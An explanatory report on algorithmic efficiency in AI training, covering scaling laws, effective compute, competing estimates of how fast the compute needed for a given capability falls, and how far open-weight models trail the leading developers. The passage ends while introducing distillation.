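# Algorithmic efficiency, compute overhang and AI timelines: does tenfold cheaper training bring advanced AI sooner?

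## What does it mean for AI training to become ten times cheaper?

Algorithmic efficiency in AI is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training computation. It has been rising for well over a decade, as better model designs, training methods and data let developers match older models with a fraction of the computation. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of the improvement ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

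People who try to predict when AI will reach some much higher level often start from the computation needed to get there, so a tenfold fall in that requirement might bring the date closer. But it might do little more than let a small company build, on modest hardware, what the largest developers built a year or two before. Some writers fear that a compute overhang, meaning computing power already in place but not yet turned into capability, could let a single advance cause a sudden jump.

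### Training compute and what it buys

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a developer runs text through it, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to make its predictions slightly more accurate. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed rather than the total compute used in a training run.

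Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted about two operations per parameter to run a token through the model and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text thus takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text would need about 10^26 FLOP. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that the largest training runs have probably passed that mark, and estimate that the computing for a frontier run costs about $500 million.

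Training usually happens in two stages. In pretraining, the model trains on a huge and varied dataset for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with smaller, more targeted datasets and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A saving at either stage makes training cheaper. But developers publish little about how much compute they use for post-training, so existing measurements mostly reflect pretraining, as Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

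Kaplan's team trained language models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss fell smoothly as compute rose, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplied the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Researchers call regularities like this scaling laws.

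A later version, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, take as their starting point, separates the causes:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no amount of training removes. The middle term shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows, and the last term shrinks as the amount of training data, D, grows. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. If a developer increases only N or only D, the other term soon limits further improvement, so it is more efficient to increase both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models whose slopes differ between experimental regimes. Extrapolating one far past the measured range therefore means assuming that its slope will hold.

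### Chips, methods and prices

The claim that AI has become ten times cheaper can mean quite different things. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes hardware price-performance, which determines how many operations a dollar buys, from algorithmic efficiency, which determines how much performance those operations produce.

Better chips and better training methods have both made image recognition cheaper. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least two hundredfold. The price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, which made training about four times cheaper over that period. Better methods halved the compute needed for that accuracy about every nine months, which made training about another forty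 times cheaper. Together, the two trends account for a 160-fold fall, which is most of the total, and the methods contributed far more than the chips. With hardware improvements alone, a tenfold saving would have taken between six and seven years.

The line between cheaper chips and better methods is blurry in places. Newer chips do much of their arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers, and Pilz and his co-authors treat gains like this as a mixture of hardware and software. The distinction is still clear enough to use, because of the two, only a better method reduces the number of operations in a training run.

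The price customers pay to use a model is separate from the cost of training it, and depends mostly on inference, the computation needed to run the model after training. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes between inference compute, training compute and the compute researchers use for experiments, because each plays a different role in AI progress. A company can cut its prices by running its model on faster chips or accepting a thinner margin, without saving anything on training. It can also spend more on training to make a model that is cheaper to run. Under the formula above, a smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one if it trains on enough extra data, which can take more training compute.

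Reported training costs can also be incomplete. Bengio and colleagues describe a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reportedly cost about $10,000 to fine-tune on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. That figure excludes the cost of pretraining, which DeepSeek did not report alongside it, and the cost of building the stronger model.

From here on, "ten times cheaper" means needing one tenth of the training compute for the same capability. Researchers call this a compute-equivalent gain of ten. The usual name for such gains, "algorithmic progress", is a little misleading because better data counts towards them as much as better algorithms do. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques together for this reason.

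### One curve, two readings

A graph can show capability against training compute, with compute on a scale of powers of ten (10^24, 10^25, 10^26). For any one training method, the points lie near a straight line that slopes upwards, because each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability. If a laboratory finds a method that needs a tenth of the compute to reach the same capability, the whole line shifts left by one power of ten.

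When training needs only a tenth as much compute, a capability that used to take 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25, and a budget of 10^26 FLOP reaches a capability that used to take 10^27. Pilz and colleagues call the consequences the access effect (more developers can reach a given level of capability) and the performance effect (each developer can reach a higher level).

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put numbers on the picture. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability scale, and then related a model's place on that scale to its training compute F:

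capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the slope, the capability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb, a fixed capability needs exp(Δb/k) times less compute, and a fixed budget yields Δb more capability. A tenfold reduction in compute therefore corresponds to a rise in b of k × ln(10), or about 0.39 units with their average slope of 0.168. The gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on the same scale is 0.56 units, so one tenfold gain, with the budget unchanged, would raise capability by roughly two thirds of that gap.

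That conversion is uncertain because its slope comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. The slope ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 among them, so a tenfold gain could be worth anywhere from half to about four fifths of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The single scale is also a simplification, because some models are much better at coding than their general score predicts and worse at interpreting images.

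A developer can also use part of the gain to reduce training compute and part to improve the model. Bengio and colleagues judge that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks.

Catch-up progress, the leftward reading, is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress, the upward reading, is the rise in the best capability attainable with a given compute budget. On the simple graph each implies the other, but real gains can bring one without the other. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to approach the level of an existing strong model, but Ho notes that it doesn't let a developer who has never trained beyond 10^25 FLOP reach higher capabilities with that same 10^25. The line may also change slope instead of shifting sideways, because the size of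 some gains depends on how much compute the developer uses, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues from experiments with small models.

### Effective compute and the distance to a capability

A more efficient training method works like more compute, so forecasters combine the two into one quantity called effective compute. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. If a developer uses 10^26 FLOP with a method ten times as efficient as the reference one, the run has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP, because the old method would have needed that much for the same result. The figure is meaningful only with its reference date, just as a sum in "constant dollars" needs a year.

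Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) build the same idea into the scaling law. They replace the number of parameters and the amount of data in the formula with "effective" quantities, which are the actual quantities multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with the years since the reference date. They then calculate effective compute from the two effective quantities. A limitation of this approach is that it assumes methods improve at a steady exponential rate.

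A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Many timelines express the remaining distance in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of effective compute. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount of capability. Orders of magnitude also let forecasters combine chips, money and methods, which have no common unit, because gains in each multiply together and their orders of magnitude can be added.

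*From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, through better hardware and heavier spending. It estimates that effective compute, which also includes better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, or one order of magnitude. The difference of 0.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 2.5, comes from the algorithms. The paper calls its tenfold figure conservative because some estimates of the algorithmic part are more than twice as high.

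Suppose a forecaster believes that some capability would need 10^30 FLOP with the methods of the reference date, when the largest run stands at 10^26. At one order of magnitude a year, closing that gap takes four years. This estimate depends on the assumed speed and on the 10^30 figure, which nobody can observe in advance. Researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model originally gave a median date for AGI of around 2050. Ho relays blogger Scott Alexander's criticism that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated progress in algorithms and data.

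Counted this way, a tenfold gain is one order of magnitude of progress towards new capabilities, which should therefore arrive sooner. Ho cautiously agrees that if efficiency rises very fast, leading laboratories could build AGI with much less compute than today's methods would need, and so perhaps much earlier.

The rival answer is that cheaper training mostly lowers the cost of capabilities that already exist. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 (3.7 orders of magnitude), while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5 (0.9 orders of magnitude). The paper finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where it makes known capabilities cheaper to obtain. *The Closing Window* warns that if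 the compute needed for a hazardous model keeps falling, the model will eventually fit on small clusters that no government monitors, and in the extreme case on a single consumer graphics chip.

The same efficiency gain can have both effects. A laboratory that keeps its budget at 10^26 FLOP gets a more capable model, while a smaller rival reaches an existing level of capability with less compute. The date of the next capability depends on whether the method still saves a factor of ten in the largest runs, and whether the laboratories that can afford those runs put the saving back into training.

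## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

According to most published estimates, the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls several-fold every year, but the exact rate is much less clear. Central estimates range from under 2× a year for image classifiers in the 2010s to about 60× a year for recent language models. A rate of 3× a year means that a developer needs a third of the compute to reach the same capability twelve months later.

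Developers rarely retrain an old model with new methods to measure how much less compute it needs, so researchers have to estimate the decline from released models. They either track which models reach a chosen capability level with the least compute, or fit an equation that relates every model's capability to its training compute and release date.

### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

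To use the simpler method, a researcher picks a level of capability and lists the models that reach it, with their release dates and training compute. The researcher keeps the earliest model and each later one that used less compute than every model before it, then plots the logarithm of their compute against release date and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the rate of progress.

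In an invented example, the first model to reach some level of capability used 10^25 FLOP in January 2024, a second used 10^24.4 in July 2024, and a third used 10^23.8 in January 2025. The exponent fell by 1.2 over the year, so the slope is 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. The compute requirement therefore falls by a factor of 10^1.2, or about 16, each year, which means it halves every three months.

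*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found almost the same slope in real models. Aaron Scher did the analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's composite of benchmark results, for models released from 2023 to 2025. He fitted a separate line for each capability level, and the median slope was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted more was 1.76 orders of magnitude, or roughly 60×, a year.

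Much of the gap between 16× and 60× comes from one capability level, where the compute requirement seemed to fall 30,000-fold in a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI treats that result as an obvious outlier. Scher's own forecast for the following year was about 20×, not 60×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Ho and colleagues tried the same method in 2025 to check the main result of their study of 179 models. They divided their capability scale into overlapping bands and drew a line for each band in which at least three models successively lowered the compute record. The ten usable bands gave rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. A small shift in a band's limits could change the rate greatly. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gave 300×, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7, which shares two thirds of that range, gave 10×.

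They also show how misleading a comparison of two models can be. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and the two performed similarly, but GPT-5 had used around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, over a year. Methods didn't improve that fast, and xAI may have used more compute than it needed to. When a trend line starts from an inefficient model, part of its slope reflects that model's inefficiency.

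### Fitting an equation to all the models

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the rise in capability that extra training compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual, which economists use to measure technological progress. Economists can count a country's workers and machines but not its technology, so they attribute to technology whatever growth the workers and machines don't explain.

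The result therefore depends heavily on how much capability is assumed to come from more compute alone. If that amount is too high, too little of the improvement is attributed to better methods, and the estimated fall in required compute is too slow.

Ho and colleagues used this approach in 2024, fitting their scaling law with effective parameters and data to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. They tried around 90 versions of the equation, checking each by leaving out one data point at a time and predicting it from the rest. With the version they chose, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7× reduction each year (2^(12/8.4)), which people usually round to 3×.

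This figure is more uncertain than many citations of it imply. The preprint gave a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 1.8× to 6.3× a year. But the abstract of the published version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year. The 2× to 6× range that Bengio and colleagues quote in their 2026 safety report matches the older, narrower interval.

In a 2025 study, Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores instead of text prediction, and separated the effect of compute from that of methods. They first measured the slope k, which averaged 0.168 across the three Llama families. Meta trained the four models in each family with the same methods and data, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. They then held k fixed and calculated b, the quality of the method, for every other model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing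 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is roughly 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6× a year.

However, k comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 slope gives an estimate of 4× a year, and the much flatter Llama 3.1 slope gives 20×. The intervals for the three families together range from 1×, which would mean no progress, to 50×. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it.

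When they instead estimated k from every model with known compute, the slope rose to 0.22 and the rate fell to between 2.7× and 3.5× a year. They expected a bias in that direction, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted through all of them attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. They also ran an ordinary regression of capability on compute and date together and got 20×, but compute and date rise together so closely that a regression can't easily separate their effects. The same team, using the same collection of models, therefore got answers between 2.7× and 20× depending on how it estimated the effect of compute.

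### The estimates side by side

The oldest estimate in common use is for image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, re-implemented published image classifiers and compared the compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. Ho and colleagues recount that the compute needed had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7× a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later fitted an equation to about a hundred image models and estimated a faster decline, with the compute needed halving every nine months (with an interval from 4 to 25 months).

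The table converts these results to yearly factors. It also includes Anson Ho's best guess from February 2026 and a 2025 estimate by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, which Ho lists in his review of the field.

| Estimate | Models and period | Method | Yearly fall in training compute | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Re-implementation of published models | 1.7× (44× in total) | None |
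| Epoch AI | About 100 image models | Fitted equation | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023, pretraining only | Fitted equation | 2.7× | 1.5× to 64× (90%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Language models, mostly pretraining | Fitted equation | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models up to 2025 | Fitted equation, slope from Llama families | 6× | 1× to 50× across families |
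| Same study | Same | Fitted equation, one slope for all models | 2.7× to 3.5× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| Same study | Same | Ordinary regression | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Same study | Same | Lines through cheapest models | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× across bands |
| MIRI, 2025 | Language models, 2023–2025 | Lines through cheapest models | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted mean) | 2× to 200× (80%, around a best guess of 20×) |
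| Anson Ho of Epoch AI, 2026 | Language models, including post-training | Judgement from all of the above | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

Ho calls the evidence behind his guess "pretty shoddy" and warns that the number might change from one day to the next. He still thinks "several times a year" is probably right, partly because different approaches all give fast rates.

He supports this with a simpler comparison that doesn't need a big dataset. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. One can use the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU score among OpenAI's older, non-reasoning GPT models to estimate how much more compute a model built with the old methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The estimate is 2× to 5× for each year between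 the two models. Over five years this compounds to somewhere between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, so the total is still very uncertain.

In October 2026, Tadepalli still used the 8.4-month halving time for pretraining, alongside an estimate based on the prices of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The price of using such models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell 3.22× a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, with a 90% interval from 1.54× to 6.75×.

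That figure is close to the pretraining estimates, but prices are a weak check on training efficiency. Tadepalli also cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for training.

### Why the estimates disagree

The most basic problem is a shortage of data. Estimates can only use models whose release date, capability score and training compute are known, and developers often keep the compute figure secret. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between new models once most of them score close to full marks, so it is hard to follow one measure of capability for ten years.

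The estimates also differ because the studies don't all measure the same thing. The 2024 estimate covers pretraining and ends in 2023. The faster estimates come from more recent models and from benchmark scores, which post-training can raise a great deal. Some of the disagreement could therefore be real, either because progress has sped up or because post-training has added gains the older study left out.

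Reasoning models are the clearest case. They write a long chain of intermediate text before answering a problem, and developers train them to do this mainly with reinforcement learning. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models improved results on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH (competition mathematics problems) by as much as roughly 10× more training compute would have. According to Epoch AI's summary of their finding, the improvement was, at least on some benchmarks, as large as the one from the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all modern language models.

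A one-off gain like this raises the apparent yearly rate more when the rate is measured over a shorter period. A single tenfold gain multiplies the yearly rate by √10, or about 3.2, over two years, but by only about 1.2 over eleven. Combined with an underlying rate of 3× a year, the two-year effect would be enough to produce a figure close to 10×. Ho and Berg's result could therefore explain much of the gap between the older and newer estimates, at least for science and mathematics questions. It would also mean that the faster rate won't continue unless developers keep finding gains of that size.

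Other figures for post-training are rough. Ho lists a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, which estimated that most individual post-training techniques gave gains between 5× and 30×, and an informal figure of 3× a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Public data on post-training compute is also scarce, so the totals are distorted. If an estimate includes the capability gained in post-training but omits the compute used there, the methods look more efficient than they are. Reasoning models also use far more compute to answer each question, and none of that counts as training compute.

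Developers may also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had publicly reported results with benchmarks on which they had not. Models scored only 0.12 capability units higher on the reported ones, compared with normal progress of 0.55 units a year, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. On Ho and colleagues' average slope, 0.12 units is worth about a factor of two in compute, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

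### Do better laboratories also use more compute?

A more awkward statistical problem comes from how developers decide how much compute to use. The 2024 equation assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, so every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is implausible and works out what follows if it is false.

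The estimated rate of progress is β_year/β, where β_year measures how quickly the loss falls over time when the amount of data stays the same, and β measures how strongly more data reduces the loss. If the best-funded laboratories have both the largest datasets and the best methods, their models will be better for both reasons, but the fitted equation attributes the whole advantage to data. This makes β too high and the estimated rate of progress too low.

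The bias can also go the other way. A laboratory with excellent methods might not pay for an enormous dataset if it can already beat its competitors with a modest one. The models with the most data would then tend to have worse methods, so the estimate of β would be too low and progress would look faster than it is.

Whitfill simulated both situations using the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, with true progress set at 45% a year. The equation gave 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality of method was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that the exact sizes of these errors depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

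Whitfill has one piece of evidence suggesting that selection bias makes the 2024 study's estimate of progress too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed, and so avoid this bias, put β at around 0.37. The 2024 study put it at around 0.04. If selection bias explained the whole difference, the true rate of progress would be about a ninth of the estimate. An 8.4-month halving time would become more than six years, equivalent to efficiency gains of about 12% a year. Whitfill presents this as a first pass, since the two numbers could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 team attributed the difference to the scale of the models in its dataset.

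The two-step method from 2025 mostly avoids this bias because it measures the effect of compute within families where the methods don't change. Its estimate of 4× to 20× a year is therefore some evidence against a ninefold correction, though it has a different weakness, which is that it relies on twelve Llama models. Whitfill would prefer to run experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, so that developers' choices can't affect the result.

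### Byrnes's case that the usual rates are misleading

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts the fast rates for a different reason. He lists the known improvements and checks whether they add up to those rates. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience training language models.

He thinks they don't. He accepts that the Transformer was a huge advance and that developers gained from correcting the balance between model size and training data in 2022. Apart from those, he thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm have reduced training compute by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes up to 3× to mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network is active for each token. He attributes less than 1.5× to five smaller changes that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* covered, and perhaps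 2× to everything its experiments didn't cover.

He explains the two best-known claims of faster progress separately. He argues that the 2024 study's halving time of eight months is largely a by-product of how the study measured progress. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute, so developers who adopted it in 2018 and then only scaled up would seem to improve their algorithms every year without inventing anything.

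The other claim comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company gets 60% of the theoretical speed out of its chips, then buys more and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then get back to 60%. If the company calls this a 1.5× algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it has counted the same improvement twice.

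As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source project by Andrej Karpathy. It matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, compared with around $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes's rough guess is that cheaper hardware cut the cost 6×, better learning algorithms 5×, more efficient use of the chips 2.5×, and better data 8×.

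Byrnes's split is useful even to people who disagree with him. Only the algorithms and the data count towards a compute-equivalent gain, so his numbers give a gain of 5 × 8, or 40×, in seven years, which is about 1.7× a year. Part of the gap between his 30% and the usual 3× exists because his 30% leaves out data.

One reader commenting on the essay argued that Byrnes was wrong to set aside reinforcement learning and other post-training as impossible to express in terms of efficiency, since a small model with good post-training can match a much larger one without it. This seems right, and Ho and Berg use the same reasoning to quantify the efficiency gain from reasoning models.

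Another reader listed more than a dozen techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that were not tested in the experiments Byrnes relied on. One was Muon, a training method that the reader credited with a twofold saving by itself. A researcher who had worked on the experiments confirmed that they deliberately covered only innovations up to mid-2023 and that the later ones matter. After such comments, Byrnes raised his estimate of the gain from 3×–5× to 10×.

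The same reader also gave evidence that partly supports Byrnes. In large training runs between 2019 and 2025, developers got between 30% and 55% of the theoretical speed out of their chips, with no strong upward trend. Engineers seem to work hard just to keep larger clusters as efficient as smaller ones, so their work on chip utilization probably doesn't explain a rapid exponential improvement.

The reader and Byrnes also disagreed about Gopher, a model that DeepMind built in 2021. By the reader's comparison, Gopher matched two families of models from 2023 on a common-sense benchmark with roughly a tenth of the compute. The reader saw this as proof of large gains from better methods. Byrnes replied that better data could explain it just as well, since DeepMind had about twenty times as much text from books. Either way, if the comparison holds, a rich laboratory was about ten times more efficient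 than smaller groups working two years later. By Whitfill's reasoning, the fitted equations understate progress in that situation.

Ho responded to similar points in his own review for Epoch AI. He agrees that better data and the growing benefit of a few older ideas explain much of the measured gains. But he doesn't want to rely too much on one set of small experiments, and he kept his best guess at 10× a year.

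### What range is reasonable

Efficiency has very probably improved by more than 1.5× a year, counting data as well as algorithms. Even Byrnes, among the most sceptical people to have looked at the question, gives a breakdown of nanochat that implies 1.7×. Whitfill's ninefold correction looks too strong, because at 12% a year efficiency would only have doubled in seven years, while Byrnes allows 5× from learning algorithms alone.

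There are also good reasons to doubt the highest figures. Ho notes that his own guess of 10× a year would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs. He finds that hard to believe if algorithms alone produced the gain. A rate of 60× a year would be even harder to sustain, since it would compound to 3,600× in two years.

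In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied about 7,000 model checkpoints (saved versions of models) from 2022 to 2026. They used older models to estimate the best score developers could reach on six benchmarks with a given pretraining budget, then checked whether the same limits fitted newer models. On four of the six, the limits held with an error below 2%, but in mathematical reasoning the best attainable score kept rising. The limits may have held partly because scores on some benchmarks were already close to the maximum. Still, if the compute needed for every capability were falling tenfold each year, one would expect more of these limits to have risen.

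A reasonable central estimate is that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by 3× to 10× a year, though anything from 2× to 20× is plausible. The lower end fits pretraining and the comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The upper end fits the last few years, when reasoning models brought a large gain on science and mathematics benchmarks. A tenfold fall takes about 25 months at 3× a year and 12 months at 10×.

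## Which efficiency gains raise the best models, and which only help others catch up?

Those rates measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. They don't show whether the same methods also improve the best models. A method can do that only if the leading developers can use it and it still saves compute in training runs as large as theirs. Some methods fail one of these conditions. Distillation, for example, is a common way to copy a strong model with less compute, but it can't begin until somebody has built the strong model.

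### What happens when everyone gets the same method

Pilz and colleagues model a developer's spending in two steps. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget C = f_h(i), where f_h stands for the price-performance of hardware. The training methods of the day, f_a, then turn that budget into performance:

p = f_a(C) = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a model's loss. Over time, better chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. These improvements lower the cost of reaching a given performance (the access effect) and raise the performance a given investment can achieve (the performance effect).

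Their example has three developers whose budgets never change: a large investor trying to build the most capable models, a company that spends a moderate amount on AI for its own products, and an individual or small academic group. "Capability X" appears once a model's performance passes some level, which none of the three can reach at first. The large investor reaches it after one round of efficiency improvements, the company after two, and the individual or academic group after three. By then the large investor's models are far beyond that level, so the investor has probably found newer abilities that the others can't reproduce.

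In the straight-line relationship from the first section, capability = k × ln(F) + b, F is training compute and b is the quality of the method. If two developers use the same method, b is the same for both, and the gap between them is k × ln(F₁/F₂), which depends only on the ratio of their compute. If both adopt a better method, b rises equally for each, so the leader stays ahead by the same amount.

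If efficiency improves by 3× to 10× a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute will take 12 to 25 months to reach the leader's present level. By then the leader will have advanced by the same amount, so the follower can't catch up just by waiting.

Pilz and his co-authors then relax the assumption that budgets are constant. The leaders' budgets have grown fastest. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Such spending widens the gap between leaders and other developers, regardless of changes in efficiency.

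Developers don't all have access to the same methods either. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. A secret method raises b only for the developer that has it. If that developer is the leader, the best models improve, but other developers' costs don't fall until the method leaks, an employee takes it to a competitor, or another lab rediscovers it. Companies that design their own chips can get a similar private advantage in f_h.

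Once the best developer reaches a performance ceiling, better methods can only help others catch up. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had hardly anything left to gain. The ceiling can also be practical. If a voice-controlled device needs to recognise only a fixed set of commands, making it better at recognising rarer words doesn't make it more useful.

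In competitive tasks, a small lead can matter a lot even when performance is near its ceiling. In algorithmic trading, for example, a marginal speed advantage can be enough to exploit small market inefficiencies. But for noncompetitive tasks that AI already does almost perfectly, the benefit of a tenfold saving should be almost entirely an access effect.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models give a rough measure of how far the best publicly available AI trails the leaders. Epoch AI compared the two groups on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag between the two dates averaged four months. It rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must be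 higher than the older model's.

The average difference in score was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the same as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. A previous estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 gave a lag of three months, so on this measure the followers haven't been catching up.

Lags in particular fields can be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag at six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October 2026 analysis) and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly (September analysis). AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, a smaller gap than the six to ten months AISI found in earlier internal tests.

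All these numbers may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones. Leading laboratories also sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, which compares results on public and private benchmarks, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. Doubling Epoch AI's overall figures would give a lag of eight to twelve months.

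Even that lag is rather short, given how much less compute the followers have. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. This is total spending, not the size of one training run, so it's only loosely comparable with the 12 to 25 months calculated above. Still, companies in that position would probably be further behind if they relied only on general progress in methods.

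Two models in Epoch AI's data show how quickly followers can catch up. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scores 150.0 on the index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot, came out less than six months later and scores 148.2, which is within the margin of error. Its training took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about one eleventh of the 6.6 × 10^25 estimated for GPT-5. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative, and comparisons of two models can mislead badly. But if the estimates are roughly right, Moonshot matched GPT-5's score within half a year using about a tenth of the training compute.

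Such a saving may be due more to the older model's inefficiency than to advances in the newer one, as with Grok 4 and GPT-5. A commenter on MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress argued that the estimate depended mostly on a few inefficient models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3.

The commenter proposed distinguishing how fast the most efficient methods improve from how much cheaper it becomes to match the first model to reach a given capability. Only an advance in the most efficient methods can make the best models more capable.

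### Savings that depend on a better model

Distillation, or training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs, is an obvious way for a follower to advance faster than general progress allows. Ordinary training text shows a model only which token came next, whereas a stronger model (the teacher) can supply, for example, the probability of every possible next token or a complete worked solution to a problem. The smaller model (the student) therefore learns more from each example.

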